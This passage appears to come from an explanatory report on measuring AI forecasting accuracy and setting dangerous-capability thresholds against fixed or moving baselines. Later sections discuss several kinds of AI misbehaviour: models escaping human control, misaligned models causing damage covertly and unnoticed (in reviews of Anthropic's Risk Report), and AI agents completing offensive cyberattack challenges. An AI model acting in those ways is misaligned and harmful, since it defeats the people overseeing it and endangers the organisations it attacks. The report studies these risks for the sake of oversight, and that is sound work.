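The questions also changed. The 2024 seasons used only yes-or-no questions, and the 2025 seasons added numeric and multiple-choice ones, on which the bots did worse. From April to June 2025 they scored −32.9 on multiple-choice questions and −14.8 on yes-or-no questions. Only the yes-or-no score is comparable with the 2024 scores of −11.3 and −8.9, and the difference is well within the margin of error.

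The professionals may also have improved as fast as the bots. They had practised working as a team, borrowed each other's methods and gained access to better AI tools.

The site ran one bot on GPT-4o throughout, and its falling rank is some evidence that the other bots were improving. It came 4th of 55, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96. The comparison isn't perfect, because the bot's news source and prompt changed, OpenAI adjusted the model, and the model's knowledge became more out of date every season. A bot using Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell less steadily, coming 13th, 42nd, 34th and 54th.

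Scores against the unchanged bot would be more useful than its rank, which depends on who joins and who drops out. Suppose that on one season's shared questions, the professionals beat the unchanged bot by 25 points and the bot team beats it by 10. Because logarithmic scores subtract exactly, the bot team's score against the professionals is 10 − 25 = −15. If the professionals beat the same bot by 35 points a year later and the bot team beats it by 20, the bot team's score against the professionals is still −15, even though both teams have gained 10 points on the bot.

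In spring 2026 the bot team gained almost 19 points on the professionals, with an interval from about 9 to 28. This change was far too large to be chance, and the bot team improved on all three types of question. However, the size of the gain also depends on the questions. If both teams give the right answer a probability of at least 95 percent on an easy question, their scores can differ by no more than about 5 points. The head-to-head score typically varied by about 18 points from question to question, down from 42, which could mean that the teams had become more alike, that the questions were easier, or both.

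Metaculus reports that, despite the near-tie, the professionals outscored the bots on 64 percent of the spring questions. Evenly matched teams would produce a split that uneven only about one time in a hundred. The bots made up the difference by winning their questions by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did so in summer.

### Same prompt, newer models

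Metaculus also enters its own bots, which use a largely unchanged prompt with newer models as they come out. The best of them came 4th, 6th, 1st, 2nd and 10th in the five tournaments up to autumn 2025. Metaculus reports that the bot in 10th place was a research-only variant, and that the best bot with the usual single prompt came 14th. In spring 2026 its best bot, which used GPT-5.1, came 18th.

The house bots fell in the rankings because the other competitors had improved. A bot using OpenAI's o3 came 2nd in the spring of 2025 and was still running a year later. When the organisers scored the house bots only against each other, GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points and o3 averaged 8.5. The intervals overlap, so GPT-5.1's lead may be luck, but there is no sign that it was worse than o3, even though it ranked much lower than o3 had in 2025.

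Some of their improvement came from scaffolding, the software that runs searches, queries several models and combines their answers, and some came from newer models. The ten best outside bots whose makers answered a survey all used GPT-5.2 or later, and nine used GPT-5.4. None of the twelve best house bots used GPT-5.4. The field also grew, from 55 bots in 2024 to 173. Even though about 60 of those were house bots, finishing 18th among 173 is not directly comparable with finishing 4th among 55.

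### ForecastBench and its difficulty adjustment

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that tries to measure accuracy across different question sets. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes how it works. Every two weeks, the institute poses 500 new yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as share prices and conflict records, and half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The human comparison comes from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, who answered one set of questions in July 2024.

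For dataset questions, the adjustment uses this model of the Brier score:

score = forecaster effect + question effect + noise

As with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a program estimates forecaster skill and question difficulty together, which works only if enough forecasters answer overlapping sets of questions. An unchanged forecaster who answers two sets makes it possible to compare their difficulty.

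Suppose lower scores are better, and an unchanged model scores 0.18 on last year's questions and 0.22 on this year's. This year's questions are therefore 0.04 harder. A new model answers only this year's questions and scores 0.19. On last year's questions it should have scored 0.19 − 0.04 = 0.15, which is 0.03 better than the unchanged model. Comparing the new model's 0.19 directly with the unchanged model's 0.18 would make it look 0.01 worse.

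The evaluator could have found the gain from this year's questions alone, since 0.22 − 0.19 is also 0.03. The evaluator needs last year's scores only to compare the new model with someone who answered just last year's questions. If a human panel scored 0.14 on those questions, the new model would be an estimated 0.01 behind it. This estimate is less certain than the gain of 0.03 because it also depends on the unchanged model's luck on both sets.

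The calculation assumes that the unchanged model is equally skilled in both years, but its knowledge becomes outdated, so it may do worse on recent events. If half the 0.04 rise came from outdated knowledge, the questions became only 0.02 harder, the new model's adjusted score is 0.17, and its gain over last year's model is 0.01. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that ForecastBench limits this error by excluding models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past the end of their training data.

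*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) found that question difficulty accounted for 62 percent of the variation in performance in one set of forecasts. In the institute's simulations, the ranking adjusted for difficulty correlated at 0.91 with the forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for raw Brier scores. The simulations can't show how well the adjustment works when real questions break its assumptions.

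### Have models matched the superforecasters?

In October 2025 the superforecasters led ForecastBench with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. The superforecasters and GPT-4.5 had answered no questions in common, so the comparison between them depended entirely on other models that had answered some questions from each set.

The Forecasting Research Institute later switched to a new scale, the Brier Index. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines it as 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so always forecasting 50 percent gives 50 and perfect foresight gives 100. The superforecasters scored 70.6 and the best models 67.9. The index ranks forecasters in the same order as Brier scores do, but equal steps on one scale are not equal steps on the other. Extending a straight line through the models' past Brier scores had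 them matching the superforecasters in March 2027, while doing the same with their Brier Index gave May. Institute staff had to withdraw a statement that the index was strictly proper, because for a single question it equals 100 times the probability given to the actual outcome, which rewards forecasters for overstating their confidence.

Models caught up sooner than either line predicted. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models with a search for recent news, and it ranked above the superforecasters on market questions.

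The one-sided p-value for the difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters was 0.41. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, it was between 0.14 and 0.16. The tests found no clear difference, but a test with too little data could miss a moderate one. By August, only 57 of the market questions that the superforecasters answered had resolved. Cassi then led on market questions by about 0.005 Brier points, while the superforecasters' score was uncertain by about ±0.017.

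Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* mainly argues that improving models were competing with people who had last forecast in 2024. Those people had also hardly updated their forecasts and had worked largely alone, although earlier research found that teams do better. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that about eight people answered each question, while its own projects usually have at least 16. The human score therefore isn't the best that superforecasters can do.

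The company also objected that the humans and the models had answered different questions. The difficulty adjustment partly addresses this, but developers can now study the types of dataset question, whereas the superforecasters were seeing them for the first time in 2024. A model trained for those types could gain an advantage that no difficulty adjustment would remove.

The benchmark also gives AI developers many attempts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey respondent who expected one of them to beat the human score by chance eventually. A model whose true accuracy is two standard errors worse than the superforecasters' has about a 2 percent chance of appearing ahead, but among 30 such models with independent errors, the chance that at least one appears ahead is 50 percent. Something like this may have happened in early 2026. Four Google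 DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary list in March, but only one did by April, after more questions had resolved.

The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges several of these problems. It warns that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, that results may shift as questions resolve, and that the evidence fits parity better than a lead for AI. It announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published results by early December.

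Some of the objections do not apply to the Metaculus results. The professionals there worked as a team and answered the same new questions as the bots, and the organisers used other questions to pick one bot team. In July Good Judgment cited those tournaments because the professionals had always won by a large margin. The spring results, published in September, showed almost no gap. The best bots were therefore close to expert humans in two quite different comparisons in 2026. However, the bots had less time per question on Metaculus, and neither comparison covers forecasts years ahead well.

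### The market price as a moving opponent

For market questions, an evaluator can also compare each forecast with the market price, which can be read as a probability. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov define a forecaster's edge as the market's Brier score minus the forecaster's, so a positive edge means the forecaster beat the market. The price is a strong baseline because it combines the views of many traders, but it can also become more accurate, especially if traders start using the same AI models.

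Suppose a forecaster has a Brier score of 0.12 in the first year and the market scores 0.10, so the forecaster's edge is −0.02. In the second year, on equally difficult questions, the forecaster scores 0.10 and the market 0.08. The edge is still −0.02, although the forecaster's error fell by a sixth. Someone who copied the market price in the second year would score 0.08 and appear more skilled than the forecaster, even if they had no forecasting skill.

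Models copy market prices when they are given them. ForecastBench includes a recent market price in its prompts, and Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it received. The two were identical on 26 of 122 questions. When ForecastBench ran its own models with and without the price, their median Brier Indexes were 68.1 and 51.5, respectively. The score without the price is barely better than that of always forecasting 50 percent.

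In August 2026 Dominus calculated that a forecaster who submitted the price from the prompt unchanged would score a Brier Index of 70.93 on ForecastBench's market questions. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6, but three-quarters of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than copying the price.

Dominus also tested 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. After a correction for running so many tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Without the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) were both significantly better. Other people had already singled out these two, so Dominus had not picked them from the 527 for their good results. The adjusted scores in the test use the market price on the day forecasts were due, although the analysis describes it as the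 price forecasters saw, which was from ten days earlier. The later price was more accurate, so the test was harder than described, and fewer than 442 entries might have been significantly worse than the price forecasters saw.

The superforecasters also saw market prices, so the prices did not give the models an unfair advantage. Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters had received easier questions. Forecasters generally do better against the market when its price is near 50 percent, but correcting for the mix of questions only changed the superforecasters' edge from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

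The published index is a less reliable guide to changes over time. The superforecasters fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August without making any new forecasts. Their edge over the market stayed at 0.0173. To turn an edge into an index, ForecastBench subtracts it from the market's average Brier score, and that average rose from about 0.056 to 0.077 as harder questions resolved:

April: 100 × (1 − √(0.056 − 0.017)) ≈ 80

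August: 100 × (1 − √(0.077 − 0.017)) ≈ 76

Cassi's system led the August leaderboard, but comparing its August score of 76.6 with the humans' April score of 80.3 would have put the humans well ahead.

Ranking forecasters by their edge over the market doesn't identify those who copy its price either. Vaticinus Research (2026) points out in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* that the market's score on a shared set of questions is the same for everyone. Subtracting each forecaster's score from it therefore doesn't change the ranking, so a copier still ranks above an independent forecaster with a worse Brier score.

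Vaticinus, which develops forecasting systems, instead measured how much information a forecast adds to the market price. It predicted outcomes from the price alone, then from the price and the forecast together, and compared the logarithmic scores. Over 25 ForecastBench rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, adding the models' forecasts raised the score by about 0.001, and this gain showed no sign of growing over time. Adding superforecasters' forecasts raised it by about 0.09, which means about 9 percent more probability on the actual outcome. The superforecaster result comes from one round with 56 market questions, so the size of the difference between superforecasters and models is very uncertain. Systems that did their own research seemed to add somewhat more than plain models.

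The models and the market may have improved together, but a user who could already see the market price would have gained little from most of these models' forecasts. Murphy found something similar when comparing four AI systems, on past questions, with a rule that used market prices for market questions and historical frequencies for dataset questions. Only Murphy's own system beat the rule significantly overall, and its clear gains were on dataset questions.

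### Running a tournament that can show absolute gains

1. Before the season starts, choose several unchanged reference forecasters. Save each model's weights, prompt, research tools and number of runs. Include a simple statistical rule, such as the historical frequency of similar events, because it doesn't depend on a model's training data. When a reference model becomes too old, run it alongside its replacement for at least one season.

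2. Give the same new questions to every forecaster at the same time, and report each type of question separately. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an edge of 0.02 over the market, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that an evaluator needs about 350 resolved forecasts. An edge of 0.01 takes about four times as many.

3. Record the market price when each forecast arrives and score it as a competitor. Run the models both with and without the price in the prompt, and check whether those with search tools looked it up anyway.

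4. Recruit a new human panel every year and give it a random sample of the same questions. Record how long the members had, whether they worked together and which AI tools they used. People learn, so even a panel with the same members can't replace the unchanged references.

5. Ask each developer to name one main entry in advance. If a system is chosen because it came first, test it again on new questions before reporting that it beats humans.

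6. Estimate the change in difficulty from the unchanged references, and save the estimates so that later updates don't alter old results.

7. Publish both kinds of score with their intervals: raw and difficulty-adjusted Brier scores to track accuracy, and head-to-head or peer scores to compare the competitors.

For example, two seasons might give these Brier scores:

| | First year | Second year | Second year, adjusted | Gain |
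|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Best AI system | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Human panel | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Market price | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The raw scores of the AI system, the humans and the market all got slightly worse, and the gaps between them did not change. Only the comparison with the unchanged model shows that all three improved. But if the score of a rule based on historical frequencies had gone from 0.20 to 0.22, the estimated rise in difficulty would be 0.02 based on the rule and 0.04 based on the unchanged model. The evaluator should then report a gain of between 0.01 and 0.03 and check whether the unchanged model's knowledge has become outdated.

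## Choosing the baseline for dangerous-capability thresholds

When a safety policy judges each new AI model by the risk it adds beyond that of models already available, the baseline moves, as it does for a forecaster trying to beat the market price.

Suppose a policy allows a release if the model adds no more than 5 percentage points to a novice's chance of breaking into a standard test network. Without AI, novices succeed 10 percent of the time. Companies A and B then take turns releasing models:

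| Release | Company | Novices' success rate | Rise over the best available model | Rise over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 13% | 3 points | 3 points |
| 2 | B | 16% | 3 points | 6 points |
| 3 | A | 19% | 3 points | 9 points |
| 4 | B | 22% | 3 points | 12 points |
| 5 | A | 25% | 3 points | 15 points |

All five releases pass, although together they raise the success rate by 15 points, three times the limit. A single model that raised the rate from 10 to 25 percent would have failed, so companies can reach the same level of risk through several smaller releases. If the policy had compared each model with no AI, the second release would have failed.

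Small steps are also hard to measure. With 100 attempts per model, the difference between two success rates near 20 percent has a standard error of almost 6 points, so a rise of 3 points could easily go unnoticed. Reducing the margin of error on that difference to 3 points would take about 1,400 attempts per model, whereas 100 would probably be enough to detect the full rise from 10 to 25 percent.

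### Four baselines for one model

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, distinguish marginal risk from absolute risk, the total amount. They list several possible baselines, and the choice can decide whether a model passes. For the fifth release in the example, the results are:

| Baseline | Success rate with the baseline | Rise | Within the 5-point limit? |
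|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10% | 15 points | No |
| Best model on a fixed date (release 1) | 13% | 12 points | No |
| Company A's previous model (release 3) | 19% | 6 points | No |
| Competitor's current model (release 4) | 22% | 3 points | Yes |

A no-AI baseline measures the full effect of AI, but the evaluator needs people who work without AI. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that studies of biological and cyber risks typically compare a model with internet searches. Many search engines now show AI-written answers, so the evaluator has to control what the comparison group can see.

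A fixed-date baseline avoids this problem if somebody has saved the old models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses one in its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if it lets a well-funded team do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote defines "otherwise" as a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so a better model from a competitor in 2026 doesn't make the threshold harder to cross.

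The developer's own previous model is the easiest baseline to test because the developer has the model and knows its settings, but this baseline changes with every release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* calls it a "slippery slope" for developers to judge each open-weight release against their last one. Using a competitor's model as the baseline has the same problem, and the developer usually knows less about that model.

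Companies do not always state which baseline they use. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates baselines without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from baselines that include the riskiest models already available. It found that developers' policies were inconsistent about which they meant.

The speed of progress needs a fixed baseline too. One of Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research is a doubling of the rate of progress that automation could plausibly have caused. Anthropic compares the current rate with the fastest rate it saw over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to the research. If AI normally became nine times better in a year by some measure, a doubled rate would make it 9 × 9 = 81 times better in a year. If the baseline were the previous year's rate, progress could speed up by half every year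 without ever counting as a doubling, even though it would be 2.25 times as fast after two years.

### What company frameworks say

Several developers have published safety frameworks describing how they test their most advanced models and respond to severe risks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the frameworks differ in their thresholds, how often they require tests, and how much room they leave between a test result and a threshold. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with frameworks in October 2025. At least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk a model adds beyond that already posed by competitors' models.

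The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a section on marginal risk that lets OpenAI change its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets four conditions for doing this. The company must confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The last condition also depends on the other developer, so if that developer weakens its safeguards further, OpenAI's minimum falls too.

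Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allows lower security for a model whose capabilities don't differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a similar passage about releases that lets Google consider whether another company's public model has reached the same capability level with weaker protection against misuse. Microsoft's framework compares a model with currently available tools, including open-weight models, and Amazon's compares it with public research and existing tools, so these baselines rise as the tools improve.

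Meta's February 2025 framework has the narrowest test. A model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies release equally capable models in the same week, attackers could use either one, so neither is critical by this definition. Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in law, in which a worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines and exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the worker's disease. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all of them liable.

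Anthropic's policy has changed the most. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version tied safeguards to an acceptable level of risk and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place. A clause added in October 2024 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to reach an acceptable level of absolute risk regardless of what other developers do. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who said such promises made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

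The July 2026 version separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of other companies from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to following the recommendations only where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The baseline for new chemical and biological weapons is still 2023, so the test can stay fixed even though the company's response depends on its competitors. A fixed baseline is much better than a moving one because outsiders can still see whether a model has crossed the threshold.

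The wording of a threshold can also change. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares earlier and later versions of companies' frameworks. One threshold for AI research originally applied to a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development substantially, but the later version covers only a model that "has been used" to do so. A test before release could show that a model had crossed the original threshold, whereas the revised threshold isn't crossed until someone has used the model to achieve that speedup. An evaluator should therefore save the text of the threshold along with the result.

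### The case for comparing with existing models

Safeguards prevent harm only if the attacker couldn't easily do the same thing another way. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, make this argument for models that anyone can download, saying that another release adds little risk if the capability is already easy to get elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly says in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that safety frameworks are most valuable for models that add risk beyond that of existing tools.

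In the example, suppose every attacker can already use release 4. Blocking them all from release 5 would prevent at most 3 successful break-ins per 100 attempts, and the same safeguards might stop security staff from testing their own networks. A company could reasonably ask whether the benefit outweighs that harm. Williams and colleagues also accept that marginal risk is generally a sensible idea and easier to measure than the total risk of a rare catastrophe.

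Williams and colleagues object to using competitors as the baseline. A common principle in European transport requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, which sets a high baseline. A competitor clause can instead make the developer with the weakest safeguards the baseline. They doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules by pointing to a competitor with more fatal accidents.

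The argument for lower safeguards also assumes that attackers know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing by using both. Suppose that only 60 of 100 would-be attackers know about release 4 and can run it. They succeed 22 percent of the time, while the other 40 work without AI and succeed 10 percent of the time:

60 × 0.22 + 40 × 0.10 = 17.2 successes

Company A then offers release 5 without safeguards. It is so well known and easy to use that all 100 switch to it, and 25 succeed. The increase is 7.8 successes, more than twice the 3 one would predict by comparing the models.

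Other kinds of harm grow with the number of users or models. If one company's chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, more people will receive such advice when a second company weakens its chatbot's safeguards. If two companies' models each have an independent 1 percent risk of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99 percent. The second model nearly doubles the total risk, even though the first company has already taken the same risk.

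Companies may also misjudge each other's models and safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter safeguards while still unsure whether the model had reached the threshold that required them. It would have had even more trouble judging a competitor's model, and companies don't disclose all their safeguards. Pressure to release could also bias their judgement.

Even accurate comparisons can lead to the outcome in the first table, which Williams and colleagues call a "boiling frog" effect. They also describe a faster version, in which one company weakens its safeguards and others quickly follow to stay competitive. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) raises the related problem that developers mix and shift their baselines, so absolute risk can rise undetected.

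*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends stating the increase in risk in absolute terms and warns that including competitors' models in the baseline can encourage recklessness. Other industries already use absolute limits. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Estimates of AI risk are much less reliable, so the paper recommends using a risk limit to help set a capability threshold, then relying mainly on that threshold.

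The case for using marginal risk is therefore stronger when choosing safeguards than when deciding whether a model is dangerous. A company can measure the model against a fixed baseline, then consider how much a particular safeguard would achieve given what competitors offer.

### What a fixed test leaves out

A model's score on a saved network can rise without successful attacks on real organisations becoming more common, because defenders improve too. Two 2026 RAND studies illustrate both this limitation and the value of a fixed test.

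*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 people, run between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half worked without AI. The challenges included three complete multi-step attacks. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI, and most differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

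On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical experience. AI helped novices most with the first questions, perhaps by giving them basic skills or the motivation to continue. Refusals hindered the people with AI, half of whom had at least one request refused.

These results don't rule out an effect from AI. If half the participants were novices, the standard error of the difference between the two novice groups could be as high as about 11 points, so a real gain of 18 points could easily have missed statistical significance.

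The conclusion soon no longer held for current AI systems. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets a model carry out tasks on a computer. Using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, whereas people in the first study had up to eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts without meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

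Because the challenges had not changed, this was an absolute gain in what a novice could achieve with available tools. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better models, because the first study used chatbots to advise people and the second let agents do the work. Running one of the older models as an agent would separate the two causes. RAND also saw one model save time by building on what a different model had already done to the target, so an evaluator should reset the target before each run.

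Sperisen and colleagues caution that AI may also be helping defenders, an effect that attack-only tests don't measure. They recommend adding active defenders to these tests who can detect and stop an attack. But a score against each year's defenders would again measure relative capability.

Neither kind of test measures harm directly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates harm by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. It first estimates these numbers for attackers who use little or no AI, then asks experts how to adjust them in light of test results. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to scenarios such as ransomware attacks on small companies.

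Suppose 100 groups each make 12 attempts a year, 2 percent succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000:

100 × 12 × 0.02 × $500,000 = $12 million

AI then doubles the number of attempts and would raise the success rate to 3 percent, but better defences keep it at 2 percent. The balance between attack and defence looks unchanged, yet annual damage has doubled to $24 million. Without the better defences, it would have tripled to $36 million. An evaluator who measured only the success rate against current defences would miss the increase in damage, and measuring attack capability alone would leave out the damage that the better defences prevented.

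Evaluators should therefore report capability and the balance with defenders separately. They can measure both if they keep a copy of the old defence, as in the security tests described earlier. The model in that example succeeded in 30 percent of attacks on the second year's network and would have succeeded in 80 percent on the first year's. If 30 percent of organisations still run the old defences, its average success rate in the second year is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 30 = 45 percent. Readers with a better estimate of how many organisations have upgraded can repeat the calculation only if the evaluator has published both results.

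The two results also call for different decisions. A capability gain is a reason for the developer to review its safeguards, and a worse balance is a reason for organisations to improve their defences. A good balance is a weak reason to release model weights permanently, because the defences may not last. Tse and colleagues recommend more cautious capability limits for open-weight models because nobody can take the weights back.

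### When safety depends on limited capability

Some arguments for a model's safety depend directly on what it cannot do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, the pursuit of goals their developers didn't intend. Its first claim is that the models probably lack the strong covert capabilities they would need to do serious damage unnoticed. Other claims concern the models' goals and the company's monitoring.

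In an October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

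Only an absolute measure can support the claim that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe. If Anthropic showed that its model was no better at sabotage than a competitor's, both models might still be able to cause one. The evaluator needs to know which harmful tasks the model can complete and how far it is from completing the rest.

The argument also weakens as models improve. According to Anthropic's policy, a case for safety may at first rely heavily on limited capability, but will later need restrictions, monitoring and evidence about how the model tends to behave. In November, Kinniment and colleagues warned that the capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved. If a harmful task requires four times a model's current time horizon, and horizons double every four months, the model would reach the required level in eight months. Its developer should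 therefore repeat the test well before then.

A model can cross a warning threshold while the overall risk is still low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on much more non-public information than the October review. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Such a threshold is useful because it leaves time to add safeguards before limited capability stops being a good argument that risk is low.

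### A reporting template

The table below shows a completed report, with invented figures, for the hypothetical developer whose model succeeded in 30 percent of attacks in both years. Network A is a copy of the first year's defended network, and Network B is a copy of the second year's.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Success in at least 50 percent of runs on Network A, set on 3 November 2025 |
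| Fixed-standard result | Model 2 succeeded in 80 of 100 runs on Network A, compared with 30 of 100 for Model 1 |
| Relative result | Model 2 succeeded in 30 of 100 runs on Network B, compared with 4 of 100 for Model 1; the best competing model succeeded in 76 of 100 runs on Network A |
| Baseline and date | Novices without AI, November 2025: 2 of 40 broke into Network A within eight hours |
| Versions | Model 1 of 3 November 2025 and Model 2 of 9 November 2026, both without refusals; Network A saved on 3 November 2025 and Network B on 2 November 2026 |
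| Budget | 50 million tokens, 12 hours and one attempt per run; no internet access or human help; network reset after each run |
| Uncertainty | 95 percent intervals: 71–87 percent for Model 2 on Network A, 22–40 percent for Model 2 on Network B, and 1–17 percent for novices without AI |
| Next test | Before any release, new tool or larger budget, and no later than 1 March 2027; build a harder network if success on Network A exceeds 95 percent |

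Model 2 has crossed the threshold, since even the lower end of its interval is above 50 percent. The developer should add the safeguards it promised, even though the success rate against current defences has not changed. The results on Network B show that organisations still running the old defences would benefit from upgrading.

The competing model's score doesn't justify an exception. Model 2 leads that model by 4 points on Network A, but the margin of error is about 11 points, so the true lead could be well above 5 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 530 runs of each model. Even a precisely measured lead of 4 points would show only that both models are dangerous.

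The next test should come less than a year after the last one. In log-odds, Model 1 was 0.85 below the threshold, and Model 2, a year later, was 2.23 above Model 1. If the developer's internal versions improved at a steady rate, they crossed the threshold after about four and a half months, more than seven months before the annual test detected it.

*Silent Revision* quotes one framework that aims for tests every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. A developer could apply the sixfold rule to a time horizon, but not to an Elo rating, because Elo has no natural zero. For the success rates in the template, the developer could instead require a new test after every gain of 0.4 in log-odds on Network A, which is about half the distance between Model 1 and the threshold.
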